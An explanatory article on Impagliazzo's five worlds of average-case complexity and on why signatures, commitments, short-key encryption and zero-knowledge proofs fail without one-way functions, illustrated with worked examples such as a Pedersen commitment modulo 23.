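# Impagliazzo's five worlds and the cryptographic tools of agreement that survive in each

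## The five worlds and the tools of agreement

Impagliazzo's five worlds are possible answers to an open question in computer science: how hard are problems with easily checked solutions, on the instances that somebody can efficiently produce? Russell Impagliazzo (1995) named the worlds Algorithmica, Heuristica, Pessiland, Minicrypt and Cryptomania in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*. Leaving aside some odd borderline cases, exactly one of them is ours, but nobody has proved which. Cryptography depends on the answer, because forging a signature is a search problem, and the signature protects its owner only if that search is hard. The worlds therefore differ in the tools that parties who distrust one another can use to make an agreement and later prove what they agreed.

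### Finding an answer and checking it

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time stays below a fixed polynomial in the length n of the input, such as n^2 or n^3. The algorithm may make random choices. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm without random choices answers correctly on every input. NP is the class of problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that an efficient algorithm can check. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, Basu and Sabin (2026) illustrate the difference with a Sudoku, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check once completed.

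Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a larger case. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip of length 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone with the same data could confirm the length by adding up the legs, but researchers needed another fourteen months to show that no shorter trip exists, and the whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer. The problem of deciding whether a round trip within a given length exists is in NP, because the trip itself is the certificate. It is also NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for all its instances would yield one for every problem in NP, but solving this single instance does not.

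Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the reverse holds, so that P = NP, remains open despite the results announced in autumn 2026. In October the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how much time any algorithm needs to solve a central NP-complete problem. Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi about 25 years ago, is helping to organise an independent review, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret*. In November both companies published proofs of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the October result and raised it to 96 after the November one.

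### Hard cases and typical cases

P and NP concern the worst case, so an algorithm that fails on even one input of each length does not count as a solution. Cryptography needs average-case hardness, meaning that its problems must be hard on the instances users draw at random. If a codebreaker can read 99 messages out of 100, the code is worthless, even if the hundredth is very hard to read.

The two can differ greatly. One NP-complete problem is to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with at most three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. If a network has fifty points and a coin toss decides whether a line joins each pair, it will contain on average about 3,600 groups of four points that are all joined to one another. A single such group rules out three colours. An algorithm that looks for such a group and answers "no" when it finds one is therefore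 right on practically every coin-toss network, although nobody knows an efficient algorithm for all networks.

That algorithm fails on networks made by a different recipe, which first secretly colours the points with three colours and then tosses the coin only for pairs of different colours. Every resulting network has a three-colouring, so no foursome ever appears. A claim about the average case is therefore always about a problem together with a distribution of instances. A distribution is samplable if an efficient randomised algorithm can produce instances according to it, as both of these recipes do. Choosing the network on which the algorithm runs slowest also defines a distribution, but nobody knows how to sample from it efficiently.

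Some restriction on the distributions is necessary. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006) explain in their survey *Average-Case Complexity* that if every NP problem were easy on average under every distribution, P would equal NP, and the distinction between worst and average case would vanish. They also report an argument that any distribution that occurs "in nature" should be samplable.

A problem is easy on average if, for every samplable distribution, an efficient algorithm solves all but a small fraction of the instances. One of Impagliazzo's formulations defines "small" with a parameter δ, which the algorithm receives along with the instance. The algorithm must fail on at most a fraction δ of instances and run in time polynomial in the input length and in 1/δ.

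A polynomial average running time can become exponential when the running time is squared, so it is a poor definition of easiness on average. Bogdanov and Trevisan give the example of an algorithm that takes n^2 steps on all inputs of length n except for 2^(n/2) of them, where it takes 2^(n/2) steps. Since there are 2^n inputs, the slow ones add only one step to the average. Squaring the running time makes them add 2^(n/2) steps, so the average becomes exponential even though a typical input still takes only n^4. Leonid Levin's definition from the 1980s avoids this problem by requiring harder inputs to be rarer. The probability of an input that needs more than T steps must shrink at least as fast as some fixed power of 1/T, up to a polynomial factor in n. Impagliazzo interprets this as a contest in which anyone looking for an instance that takes the solver T steps must do the same amount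 of work, up to a polynomial, to find it.

The definition covers infinitely many problems and distributions, but checking one problem is enough. Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990 that if one rather artificial NP problem is easy on average for uniformly random inputs, then all NP problems are easy on average for all samplable distributions.

Understanding the worlds requires one more notion, the one-way function. A one-way function f is efficient to compute, but no efficient algorithm inverts it on random inputs, except with negligible probability. *Average-case complexity and Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (de Haan, 2026) defines "negligible" as smaller than 1/n^c for every constant c once n is large enough. An efficient algorithm that does succeed is called an inverter. Given f(x) for a random x, it finds some input with the same output, not necessarily x itself.

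Multiplication is the usual candidate for a one-way function. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but finding the factors of 8,633 takes longer, and nobody has published an efficient method for ordinary computers to factor products of two primes with hundreds of digits. Multiplication remains only a candidate because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. An efficient factoring method would break RSA, an encryption method used across the internet. The theoretical attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 concerns a different family, lattice-based encryption, and does not affect RSA, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

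### Professor Grouse and the young Gauss

Impagliazzo explains his worlds by continuing a schoolroom legend. A teacher, whom he calls Professor Grouse, told his class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and the young Carl Friedrich Gauss had the answer at once. In Impagliazzo's telling Grouse then becomes obsessed with revenge. He wants to humiliate Gauss in front of the class with a problem that the boy cannot solve. But he must be able to present an answer afterwards, and the class must be able to see that it is right, so his problems have to come from NP. His chances depend on which of these conditions holds:

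| World | Defining condition |
|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it, such as efficient algorithms with random choices for all NP problems |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case, but all of them are easy on average |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but two strangers cannot agree on a secret over a public channel |
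| Cryptomania | Two strangers can agree on a secret over a public channel |

In Algorithmica, Grouse cannot stump Gauss, because Gauss can turn any method the class would use to verify Grouse's answer into a method for finding one.

In Heuristica, problems that would stump Gauss exist, but they are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss cannot solve in a day, and a year to find one that would take him a month.

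In Pessiland, Grouse can easily produce problems that Gauss cannot solve, but Grouse cannot solve them either. Suppose he had an efficient procedure that turned random bits into a hard problem together with its solution. The map from the bits to the problem would be an easily computed function, and in Pessiland all such functions have inverters. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) uses this as an equivalent way to state the condition. Gauss would run the inverter on the problem to recover bits that produce it, then run Grouse's procedure on those bits to get a solution. Impagliazzo calls Pessiland the worst of all possible worlds.

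In Minicrypt, Grouse can finally stump Gauss by using a one-way function f. He picks x at random, computes y = f(x), writes y on the blackboard and asks for any input that f maps to y. Grouse already knows one, but Gauss cannot find any. In Cryptomania, Grouse and his favourite pupil can even talk aloud in class, with Gauss listening to every word, and end up with a problem that both of them can answer and Gauss cannot.

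If strangers can agree on a secret in public, one-way functions exist; if one-way functions exist, some NP problem is hard on average; and if some NP problem is hard on average, P ≠ NP. Nobody knows how to prove any of the converses, so there are five worlds to consider instead of two. Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson's feeling, in late November, that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Such a proof would rule out only the main form of Algorithmica. The other four worlds would remain possible, including two without one-way functions.

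According to *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), a short blog post, most computer scientists believe we live in Cryptomania or Minicrypt. Impagliazzo himself made no firm guess. In 1995 he judged Cryptomania closest to the real world because RSA was secure as far as anyone knew, but in the same passage he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best".

### What the definitions leave out

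Impagliazzo assumes that if an algorithm exists, the inhabitants of the world know it, but in our world an algorithm can exist without anyone knowing it. If P = NP and nobody has found the algorithm, we already live in Algorithmica, and banks still sign their payments without harm. No invention can change which world we live in, because that is a mathematical fact, but what an attacker can do this year also depends on what people or their machines have discovered.

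He also sets aside the size of the polynomial, so an algorithm with running time n^100 counts as fast. On an input of two bits, such an algorithm could take 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, which would take a computer performing a billion billion steps per second some 40,000 years. De Haan calls this kind of P = NP "weirdland" and notes that, strictly speaking, the five cases are not exhaustive. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the American standards institute NIST, told Basu and Sabin that if P = NP were proven, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice".

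Two further simplifications matter less often. The five worlds ignore the possibility that an algorithm might be fast for some input lengths and slow for others. Impagliazzo remarks that in that case, technological progress would move us back and forth between worlds. He also leaves the kind of computer open, so the same mathematics could put people with quantum computers in a different world from people with ordinary ones.

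Impagliazzo counts a world as possible if its defining condition holds with some oracle, an imaginary box that answers any question of a fixed type in a single step. Every algorithm, the honest user's as well as the attacker's, can consult the same box. For Algorithmica, he cites a 1975 construction by Baker, Gill and Solovay.

The test is useful because many proof techniques still work when everyone has access to the same oracle. If Pessiland holds relative to some oracle, those techniques cannot rule it out. Other techniques do not carry over to oracles, so a world that passes the test may still turn out to be contradictory without the oracle. Impagliazzo calls the criterion "far from a definitive answer" and hopes that someone will eliminate a world or two, preferably Pessiland. When he wrote, he knew of an oracle for the version of Heuristica in which the algorithm is always fast but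 occasionally wrong. He knew of none for Levin's stricter version, in which the algorithm is always right but occasionally slow.

### What a recorded promise may need

Suppose two governments have fought over a border, and one promises to withdraw its troops on 1 June. Cryptography can help establish who promised what and control who learns of the promise and when, but it cannot make the government keep its word.

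Anybody can type such a promise under a ministry's letterhead, so the neighbour needs proof of who made it. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key signs messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed them. The usual standard requires that a forger who has obtained signatures on as many messages as he likes, all of his own choosing, still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. Readers need to get the public key from a source they trust, or they may be checking signatures against the forger's own key.

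The promise should also resist later change. For an open text, a signature is enough, because it is valid only for that exact text. If someone changes June to July, the signature check fails. The ministry could still sign a second, contradictory promise, but then the neighbour can produce both.

The problem is harder if the date must stay secret until it arrives. The neighbour must not be able to read it now, but wants to be sure that the ministry cannot quietly replace it. A commitment is a two-step protocol that fixes a value now and reveals it later, like a sealed envelope on a table between the parties. It is hiding if the receiver learns nothing about the value before the second step, and binding if the sender cannot change the value after the first. However, a ministry that regrets its promise can refuse the second step, leaving the neighbour with proof that a promise exists but no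 knowledge of its content. Keeping a value secret only until a set date therefore requires something besides a commitment, such as a penalty for silence or a trusted person who holds what is needed to open it.

An arbitrator may join the dispute in July, and he should not have to take either side's word. Signatures work well for him because he needs only the public key to check them. A secret code known to both governments would not help, because either government could have produced any message in it.

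Sometimes an outsider should be able to verify one property of a promise without seeing the rest, for instance that the sealed date falls within the current year. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the checker that such a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A dishonest prover has almost no chance of passing with a false statement. The proof reveals nothing else in the sense that the checker could have produced a record of the whole conversation without the prover, so he cannot have learned anything further from it. In the basic form, where the checker asks questions and the prover answers, this also means that the record convinces nobody who was absent, because the checker might have made it up. To convince third parties, the prover must repeat the conversation with each of them or use a variant that yields a single proof for all readers.

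The two governments may want to negotiate in private before they promise anything. If their envoys can meet, they can exchange a secret key by hand. Otherwise they need key agreement, a protocol that lets two parties with no shared secret establish one over a channel that others can read. Impagliazzo identifies public-key cryptography with this task, which is possible in Cryptomania but not in Minicrypt. Key agreement protects against eavesdroppers but does not show who is at the other end of the line, so in practice the parties combine it with signatures.

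They may also want privacy from each other. Suppose one side would accept a demilitarised zone of some minimum width, the other would concede some maximum, and neither wants to name its figure first. Secure computation lets the parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the result, which here would be a yes or no on whether their positions overlap. Impagliazzo's own examples are electronic voting and anonymous digital cash.

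### Attackers with and without limits

Each of these definitions states what a forger, a sender or a listener cannot do, but not how much computing power they have. Computational security holds only against efficient attackers, while statistical security holds even against attackers with unlimited computing power, who can succeed only with negligible probability.

The one-time pad, an old encryption method, meets the higher standard. Sender and receiver share a random string of bits as long as the message, and the sender flips each message bit where the string has a 1. Every possible message leads to the same distribution of encrypted texts, which is de Haan's definition of perfect secrecy, so no amount of computing helps an eavesdropper tell one message from another. However, the parties cannot reuse any of the string, so they need as many shared secret bits as they will ever send. The computational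 definition is weaker. It requires only that an efficient attacker who may pick any bit of the message cannot guess it with a probability noticeably above one half.

A signature scheme with a fixed public key can be at most computationally secure. An attacker with unlimited time can try secret keys until he finds one that matches the public key, and then sign as the owner. Each key is quick to check, so finding a match is an NP search problem. Researchers have known since the 1980s that signatures, and other tasks whose security rests on the attacker's computational limits, are possible only if one-way functions exist. Bogdanov and Trevisan state this for all cryptographic tasks, but the one-time pad is an exception because it is secure even against an attacker with unlimited time.

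A commitment can combine the two standards, with hiding that holds against any receiver and binding that holds only against efficient senders, or the other way round. The better choice depends on how long each guarantee has to last. Binding matters only until the sender opens the commitment, so a method of cheating discovered later does no harm. Hiding has to last as long as the value must stay secret. Unless the hiding is statistical, a receiver who keeps the record of an unopened commitment could read the value thirty years later if a better algorithm has been found.

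## How signatures and commitments fail without one-way functions

One-way functions do not exist in Algorithmica, Heuristica or Pessiland, so efficient functions have inverters in all three worlds. Signature schemes and commitments fail there because each contains an efficient function whose input someone must keep secret. Berman, Haitner and Tentes (2021), in *Coin Flipping of Any Constant Bias Implies One-Way Functions*, call this the core function of the tool. An attacker who can invert it can break the scheme without further insight into how the scheme works.

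### Recovering a signing key

A signature scheme starts with key generation, an efficient algorithm that turns random bits r into a secret key and a matching public key. Let K(r) be the public key alone. K is an efficient function, and its outputs on random inputs are precisely the public keys that people use. A forger can therefore proceed as follows:

1. He looks up the owner's public key, pk.
2. He runs the inverter for K on pk and obtains bits r′ with K(r′) = pk.
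3. He runs key generation on r′, which yields pk again, along with a secret key sk′.
4. He signs any message he likes with sk′.

The recovered key sk′ may differ from the owner's, but its signatures must still verify against pk, because the owner could have drawn r′ and received sk′ as her own key.

This forger does not need to see a signature, so using each key only once or keeping signed messages private does not protect the owner. Gauss used the same method in Pessiland to recover the random bits that generated Grouse's problem.

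The argument has a small gap because many definitions allow key generation to produce a faulty pair on very rare random bits, and an inverter might return those bits every time. A distributional inverter closes the gap by returning something close to a random sample from all inputs with the given output, so it returns faulty bits about as rarely as honest key generation draws them.

Signatures thus require one-way functions. John Rompel showed in 1990 that one-way functions are also enough to construct signatures, so signatures exist in Minicrypt. *One-Way Functions and Zero Knowledge* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2024) lists signatures among the tools that exist exactly when one-way functions do.

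### A sealed number modulo 23

A commitment can fail to hide the committed value or fail to bind the sender to it. Torben Pedersen's 1991 scheme illustrates both risks with small numbers.

Calculating modulo 23 means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 take eleven different values before returning to 1, since 2^11 = 2,048 = 89 · 23 + 1. The powers of 3 take the same eleven values, so both numbers have order 11. To commit to a value m between 0 and 10, the sender picks a random r between 0 and 10 and sends c = 2^m · 3^r modulo 23. To open the commitment, she reveals m and r, and the receiver recomputes c.

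Suppose she chooses m = 1 and r = 2 and sends 2 · 9 = 18. The number 18 has these possible openings:

| m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 9 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Every m has exactly one matching r, and the sender drew r at random, so the receiver can learn nothing about m from 18, however long he computes. The hiding is statistical, and in this case perfect.

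The commitment is binding only if the sender doesn't know which power of 2 equals 3 modulo 23. That power is 2^8, because 256 = 11 · 23 + 3. Anyone who knows this can write 2^m · 3^r as 2^(m + 8r), where only the remainder of the exponent modulo 11 matters. The sender committed to m = 1 with r = 2, so her exponent is 1 + 16 = 17, which leaves a remainder of 6. To open the commitment, 18, as m = 0, she needs an r for which 8r also leaves 6. She can use r = 9, since 72 = 6 · 11 + 6, and 3^9 equals 18 modulo 23.

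Conversely, anyone with two openings of the same number can compute the exponent. If 3 = 2^a and both (1, 2) and (0, 9) open 18, then 1 + 2a and 9a leave the same remainder modulo 11, so a = 8. Changing the value is therefore as hard as finding a. Finding a takes a few seconds by hand when the modulus is 23, but nobody has published an efficient method for ordinary computers when the modulus has hundreds of digits. However, the map from a to 2^a is efficient to compute, so in a world without one-way functions an efficient algorithm can invert it.

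If the sender also sends 2^r, binding becomes unconditional, but hiding becomes only computational. In the example she would send the pair (4, 18). The 4 fixes r = 2, so m has to be 1, and no amount of computing will produce another opening. But a receiver who knows the exponent 8 can now find m. He calculates 3^r = (2^r)^8 = 4^8, which leaves a remainder of 9, and divides 18 by 9 to get 2 = 2^1, so m = 1. An inverter for the same function therefore breaks the computational guarantee in both versions, which is binding in the first and hiding in the second.

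### Why every commitment has this weakness

Suppose a sender commits to a random bit m using random bits r, producing the string c. A distributional inverter for this step takes c and returns a pair (m′, r′) drawn almost uniformly from all pairs that produce c. Let q be the probability that m′ = m.

The receiver can run the inverter and guess that the bit is m′, which is right with probability q. The sender can run it too, and with probability 1 − q she obtains an opening to the other bit. Hiding requires q to be at most negligibly above 1/2, but binding requires 1 − q to be negligible, which means q must be almost 1, so no scheme can satisfy both. With q = 3/4, for example, the receiver would guess correctly three times out of four and the sender could cheat one time in four.

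If the scheme hides the bit m perfectly, each call to the inverter has a 1/2 chance of returning the opening the sender wants, and she can keep calling until she gets it. The chance that forty calls all fail is about one in a trillion.

An attacker with unlimited computing power can sample an opening by listing all pairs (m, r) that lead to c and picking one at random. Two parties who exchange only classical messages (ordinary bits) therefore cannot have a commitment that is both statistically hiding and statistically binding, even in Cryptomania. At least one of the two guarantees must hold only against efficient attackers, and without one-way functions, efficient attackers can sample openings too.

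### From any matching input to a random one

An ordinary inverter is not enough for this argument, because it may return any matching input. Given the commitment 18, it might return the opening (6, 0) every time, so a sender who had committed to 6 could not use it to find an opening to a different value.

Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved in 1989 that if one-way functions do not exist, distributional inverters exist as well as ordinary ones. Kashefi and Kerenidis (2008), in *Statistical Zero Knowledge and quantum one-way functions*, describe how to build one for an efficient function f. The construction uses a hash function h, drawn at random from a suitable family, that spreads the inputs of f over k-bit strings. It then defines a new function g(x, h) = (f(x), h, h(x)). Because g is also efficient, it has an ordinary inverter.

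To sample an input with f(x) = y, the algorithm picks a random h and a random k-bit string s and runs the inverter for g on (y, h, s). Usually no x fits, and the algorithm tries again. When one does, it is almost always the only one, so the inverter has to return it. Because s is random, every input with output y has nearly the same chance of being found.

Suppose y has 1,024 matching inputs and k is 20, which allows about a million strings. A random s then belongs to one of those inputs about once in 1,000 tries, and the chance that a given input shares its string with another is also about 1 in 1,000. If k were 5, about 32 inputs would share each string, and the inverter could return the same one every time. Because the number of matching inputs is unknown, the algorithm starts with k slightly above the input length and lowers it until an answer appears. Starting too high takes more time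 but does not make the result less random.

The result is only approximately random. If the inverter for g fails with probability at most δ²/n, where n is the input length, the final distribution is off by an amount proportional to δ. Kashefi and Kerenidis recall that any function that is even slightly hard to invert can be used to build a fully one-way function. A world without one-way functions therefore has no slightly hard functions either, so inverters this reliable exist.

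According to *Inaccessible Entropy I* (2020), the 1989 paper only sketched the proof, and a full version appeared elsewhere. *Computational Two-Party Correlation* (2021) presents the theorem as a dichotomy in which every efficient function either yields a one-way function or has a distributional inverter. A proof that a tool needs one-way functions therefore only has to identify a part of the tool that attackers must not be able to invert.

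### Protocols with several messages

The attack also applies to commitments in which the two parties exchange many messages. The core function then maps the sender's value, her random bits and the receiver's random bits to the transcript, the full record of what they sent. After both parties follow the protocol, the sender runs a distributional inverter on the transcript and obtains another value m′, along with other random bits for herself and for the receiver.

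She cannot change the receiver's actual bits, but she does not need to, because each of her messages depends only on her value, her random bits and the messages so far. Whether m′ and her new bits are consistent with her side of the transcript therefore does not depend on the receiver's bits. If they are consistent, she can open the commitment as if she had held m′ from the start. The receiver can use the same inverter to guess the value, so the two success probabilities still add up to 1.

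Coin flipping, in which two parties at a distance try to agree on a random bit that neither can steer, is harder to attack. A cheat has to act during the conversation. Before each of his messages, he can use an inverter to sample a random continuation that ends in the bit he wants, and then send the next message of that continuation. But his first such message already changes the distribution of transcripts, and the inverter is reliable only on transcripts that honest parties would typically produce.

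Impagliazzo and Luby showed only that coin flipping with a negligible bias requires one-way functions. Iftach Haitner and Eran Omri later extended the result to biases up to about 0.207, at which a cheat gets his preferred bit about 71 per cent of the time. Berman and colleagues extended it to every constant bias below one half, so even a protocol that only stops cheats from getting their way more than 99.9 per cent of the time requires one-way functions. A bias of exactly one half doesn't require them, because one party can toss a coin and announce the result.

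The attacker applies the sampling trick repeatedly. At each level, he samples continuations of the protocol in which he already uses the attack from the level below. For any desired success probability below 1, a fixed number of levels, the same for all protocols, lets at least one of the two parties reach it. The number must stay fixed because each level may increase the running time by a polynomial factor.

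### Encryption with a short key

Suppose two parties encrypt a 1,000-bit message with a shared 128-bit key. An eavesdropper has the ciphertext c and suspects that it contains a particular message m. Let f be the function that takes a key, a message and the encryption algorithm's random choices, and outputs the message and its ciphertext. The eavesdropper runs an inverter for f on (m, c).

If c contains m, the eavesdropper usually obtains a key that decrypts c to m. If c contains an unrelated message, such a key almost certainly does not exist, because the 2^128 keys can decrypt c to at most 2^128 of the 2^1000 possible messages, and a randomly chosen m is among them with probability at most 2^(−872). The eavesdropper can therefore test whether c contains m, which a secure code should prevent. Even if the key is only one bit shorter than the message, an unrelated m passes the test at most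 half the time.

The attack fails against a one-time pad because every possible message has a key that would produce the same ciphertext. Without one-way functions, parties who want to keep messages secret with a shared key must use up about one bit of the key for each bit of message.

A lecture in Aalto University's advanced cryptography course, *MS-E1687* (2024), proves more generally that one-way functions exist if two efficiently samplable distributions are clearly different to an unlimited observer but look alike to every efficient one. Without one-way functions, an efficient observer could apply a distributional inverter to a sample and learn which distribution probably produced it.

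### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof comes with a simulator, an algorithm that produces a record of the conversation without the prover's help. *One-Way Functions are Essential for Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge* (Ostrovsky and Wigderson, 1993) uses the simulator to attack the proof system. The argument is simplest when the prover sends a single message and both sides can see a shared random string. An honest prover must use the string he is given, while the simulator generates the string and the proof together.

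Chatterjee, Li and Vasudevan describe the attack in *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026). It is an algorithm that decides whether a statement x is true without a certificate for it. The algorithm draws a truly random string and uses a distributional inverter to find random bits on which the simulator would output that string. It then runs the simulator on those bits and checks the resulting proof. If x is true, the proof usually passes, because simulated records look like real ones. If x is false, the proof almost never passes, since otherwise an efficient cheat could prove false statements.

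It follows that if a problem has zero-knowledge proofs and is hard on average, one-way functions exist. The result is weaker for problems that are hard only in the worst case, because the function to invert is different for each x. For these problems, Ostrovsky and Wigderson obtained only a family of functions f_x such that every efficient attacker fails to invert at least one of them. Finding that function may be infeasible, just as finding hard instances is in Heuristica.

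Hirahara and Nanashima closed this gap for the case in which every NP problem has a zero-knowledge proof. They showed that if NP is also hard in the worst case, one-way functions exist. They need a strong form of worst-case hardness, in which even algorithms with a limited amount of extra help for each input length fail at all large lengths. Liu, Mazor and Pass (2024), in *A Note on Zero-Knowledge for NP and One-Way Functions*, gave a shorter proof in two steps:

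1. From each f_x they build a generator that stretches a random seed to twice its length. Anyone who can tell its outputs from random strings can invert f_x. They then consider the problem of recognising strings that come from any of these generators. It is in NP, with x and the seed as the certificate. Since very few strings qualify, a solver that never errs and seldom gives up must answer "no" to most random strings, but it can never answer "no" to a generator's output. It would therefore distinguish the two for every x and invert every f_x, which is impossible. So the problem is hard on average.
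2. By assumption this problem, like all others in NP, has a zero-knowledge proof. A version of the average-case theorem now yields a one-way function.

Under this strong hardness condition, Heuristica and Pessiland cannot have zero-knowledge proofs for all of NP. Algorithmica has them, but they are useless. When a problem is easy, the prover can send nothing and let the checker work out the answer, as Salil Vadhan points out in *An Unconditional Study of Computational Zero Knowledge*. Some problems have zero-knowledge proofs in every world, such as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. But without one-way functions, efficient algorithms can solve typical instances of these problems without a prover.

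Proof systems with higher error rates also fail without one-way functions. A proof system has three error rates: how often an honest proof fails, how often a false statement passes, and how well an observer can tell simulated records from real ones. But if these rates add up to 1, the system needs no assumption, because the shared string can randomly determine whether the checker always rejects, always accepts, or receives the certificate in the clear.

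The 1993 algorithm can fail when the errors are larger than negligible but smaller than in this trivial case. In *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions*, Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues (2026) construct a system in which false statements pass with probability 0.25 and the simulation error is 0.5. On this system, the algorithm accepts both true and false statements a quarter of the time. Chatterjee and colleagues repair the algorithm for single-message proofs by adding the checker's verdict to the function's output, so the inverter must look for a proof that passes. Both groups show that one-way functions exist if NP is hard in the worst case and all of NP has such proofs with errors that add up to less than 1. Chakraborty and colleagues also cover conversations with a fixed number of rounds in which the checker sends only random bits.

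### What the attacks do not reach

Without one-way functions, the attacks apply only to signatures that anyone can check with a public key and to commitments between two parties who exchange classical messages. If a notary holds the value in a sealed envelope, the receiver has no string from which to recover it. If the parties send quantum states, there may be no transcript that an inverter could take as input. Arrangements like these, which rest on trust or physics, need separate analysis.

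The attacks may also fail at some input lengths. A function counts as one-way only if every efficient algorithm fails to invert it at all sufficiently large input lengths. If no function meets this standard, each has an inverter that works at infinitely many lengths, but perhaps not at every length. A signature scheme might be breakable with keys of 1,000 bits and secure with keys of 1,001, but its users could exploit this only if they knew which lengths were safe.

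For any polynomial p, some inverter fails on at most a fraction 1/p(n) of keys, but it may not work on every key. An owner could therefore run a known inverter on fresh keys and keep a key that it fails to break. But if this procedure is efficient, it is another method of key generation, so it has its own inverter.

The time needed for inversion may matter more in practice. Impagliazzo describes Pessiland as a world where inverting a function takes roughly as long as computing it, but the theorem guarantees only polynomial time. Suppose that signing with an n-bit key takes n^3 steps and forging takes n^12. With a 256-bit key, signing takes about 17 million steps and forging takes about 8 · 10^28, or some 2,500 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps per second. Doubling the key length makes signing eight times slower and raises the forging time to about ten million years.

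## What Algorithmica, Heuristica and Pessiland each make possible

Algorithmica, Heuristica and Pessiland lack the same cryptographic tools, but they differ in what people can compute. In Algorithmica, a solver solves every NP problem. In Heuristica, it solves the ones people are likely to encounter. In Pessiland, many NP problems stay hard, but the inverters that break signatures can also be used for learning and prediction.

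### Algorithmica: finding as easy as checking

A solver for NP problems only answers yes or no, but a user can turn a yes into a solution by asking relatively few more questions. Suppose the solver has confirmed that a road map contains a round trip of at most 1,000 kilometres through all the towns. The user deletes one road and asks again. If the answer is still yes, she leaves the road out, and otherwise she puts it back. Once she has tried every road, only the roads of one such trip remain. A map with 500 roads takes 500 extra questions.

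Impagliazzo describes how this would change computing. Chip designers would state what makes a layout good and receive the best one. Programmers would describe the output they want instead of the steps to produce it. Computers would find a proof of any theorem in time that depends on the proof's length, however ingenious the proof is.

Learning would become routine too. Given examples of an expert's decisions, the solver could find the shortest reasonably fast program that reproduces them all. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* gives the classical reason to trust such a program on new cases. A program that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Since there are about 2^k programs of k bits, (k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to keep the chance that any such inaccurate program matches every example below δ.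 If a 10,000-bit program can do the expert's job, about 694,000 examples are enough to find, with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent, a program that errs on at most 1 per cent of cases.

The same power would let a computer imitate a particular person from records of their behaviour. Impagliazzo concludes that people in Algorithmica could identify one another only by physical measurements, sent over channels that nobody can tamper with. Keeping an encryption method secret would not help, because a learning algorithm could reconstruct it from a few messages and their encrypted versions.

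Some tasks need the solver twice. Suppose a designer has a circuit and wants the smallest one that computes the same function. If the circuit has 100 inputs, she cannot compare a candidate with the original on all 2^100 input combinations, but she can ask the solver whether the two circuits differ on any of them. This is an NP question, because a single combination on which they differ is a certificate. If the answer is no, the circuits are equivalent.

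She can now use the solver to test equivalence efficiently, so "Is there an equivalent circuit with at most s gates?" is also an NP question, with the small circuit as its certificate. She answers it with the solver too, lowering s until the answer is no.

This nesting squares the exponent in the running time. If the solver takes n^k steps, the equivalence test takes about s^k steps, so the second question is about s^k bits long and takes s^(k²) steps to answer. A solver with k = 2 would minimise circuits in about s^4 steps, but one with k = 10 would need s^100.

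### Testing a program on every input at once

Checking a program takes only one use of the solver. Suppose a bank's payment program must never pay out more than an account holds. The program stops within a million steps and reads 1,000 bits of input, including everything that other people send it while it runs. Whether any input makes the program break this rule is an NP question, because anyone given such an input can confirm the violation by running the program on it.

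If the answer is no, the program obeys the rule on all 2^1000 inputs. Testing could never establish this, since even for 64-bit inputs, a computer trying a billion per second would need about 585 years. If the answer is yes, further questions reveal an input that breaks the rule, bit by bit.

The limit on running time is essential, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops. An efficient algorithm must also be able to check the rule from a record of the run, which is possible for "never pay out more than the account holds" but not for "never treat a customer unfairly." The check does not protect the bank if someone later installs a different program.

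If the program makes random choices, the bank may want to know how often it breaks the rule. Impagliazzo points to Larry Stockmeyer's method for estimating the number of certificates. The solver looks for a certificate that also meets randomly chosen conditions, each of which rules out about half of the candidates. If some certificate meets 20 conditions but none meets 21, there are roughly 2^20 certificates, or about a million. Dividing that number by the number of possible random choices gives the probability of a breach.

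### A solver that anyone could write today

In theory, the inhabitants of Algorithmica don't have to wait for somebody to discover the solver. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a universal search program that finds certificates as fast as any other program, up to a constant factor. It works as follows:

1. It runs all possible programs side by side and gives each program of k bits about 1/2^k of the running time. (Each program marks its own end, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than the whole.)
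2. Whenever one of the programs produces an output, it checks whether the output is a valid certificate.
3. It stops at the first valid certificate.

If P = NP, one of these programs finds certificates in polynomial time. If that program is k bits long and takes n^3 steps, the universal search succeeds within about 2^k · n^3 steps, plus the time for the checks. Because k is the same for all inputs, 2^k is a constant and the total is polynomial.

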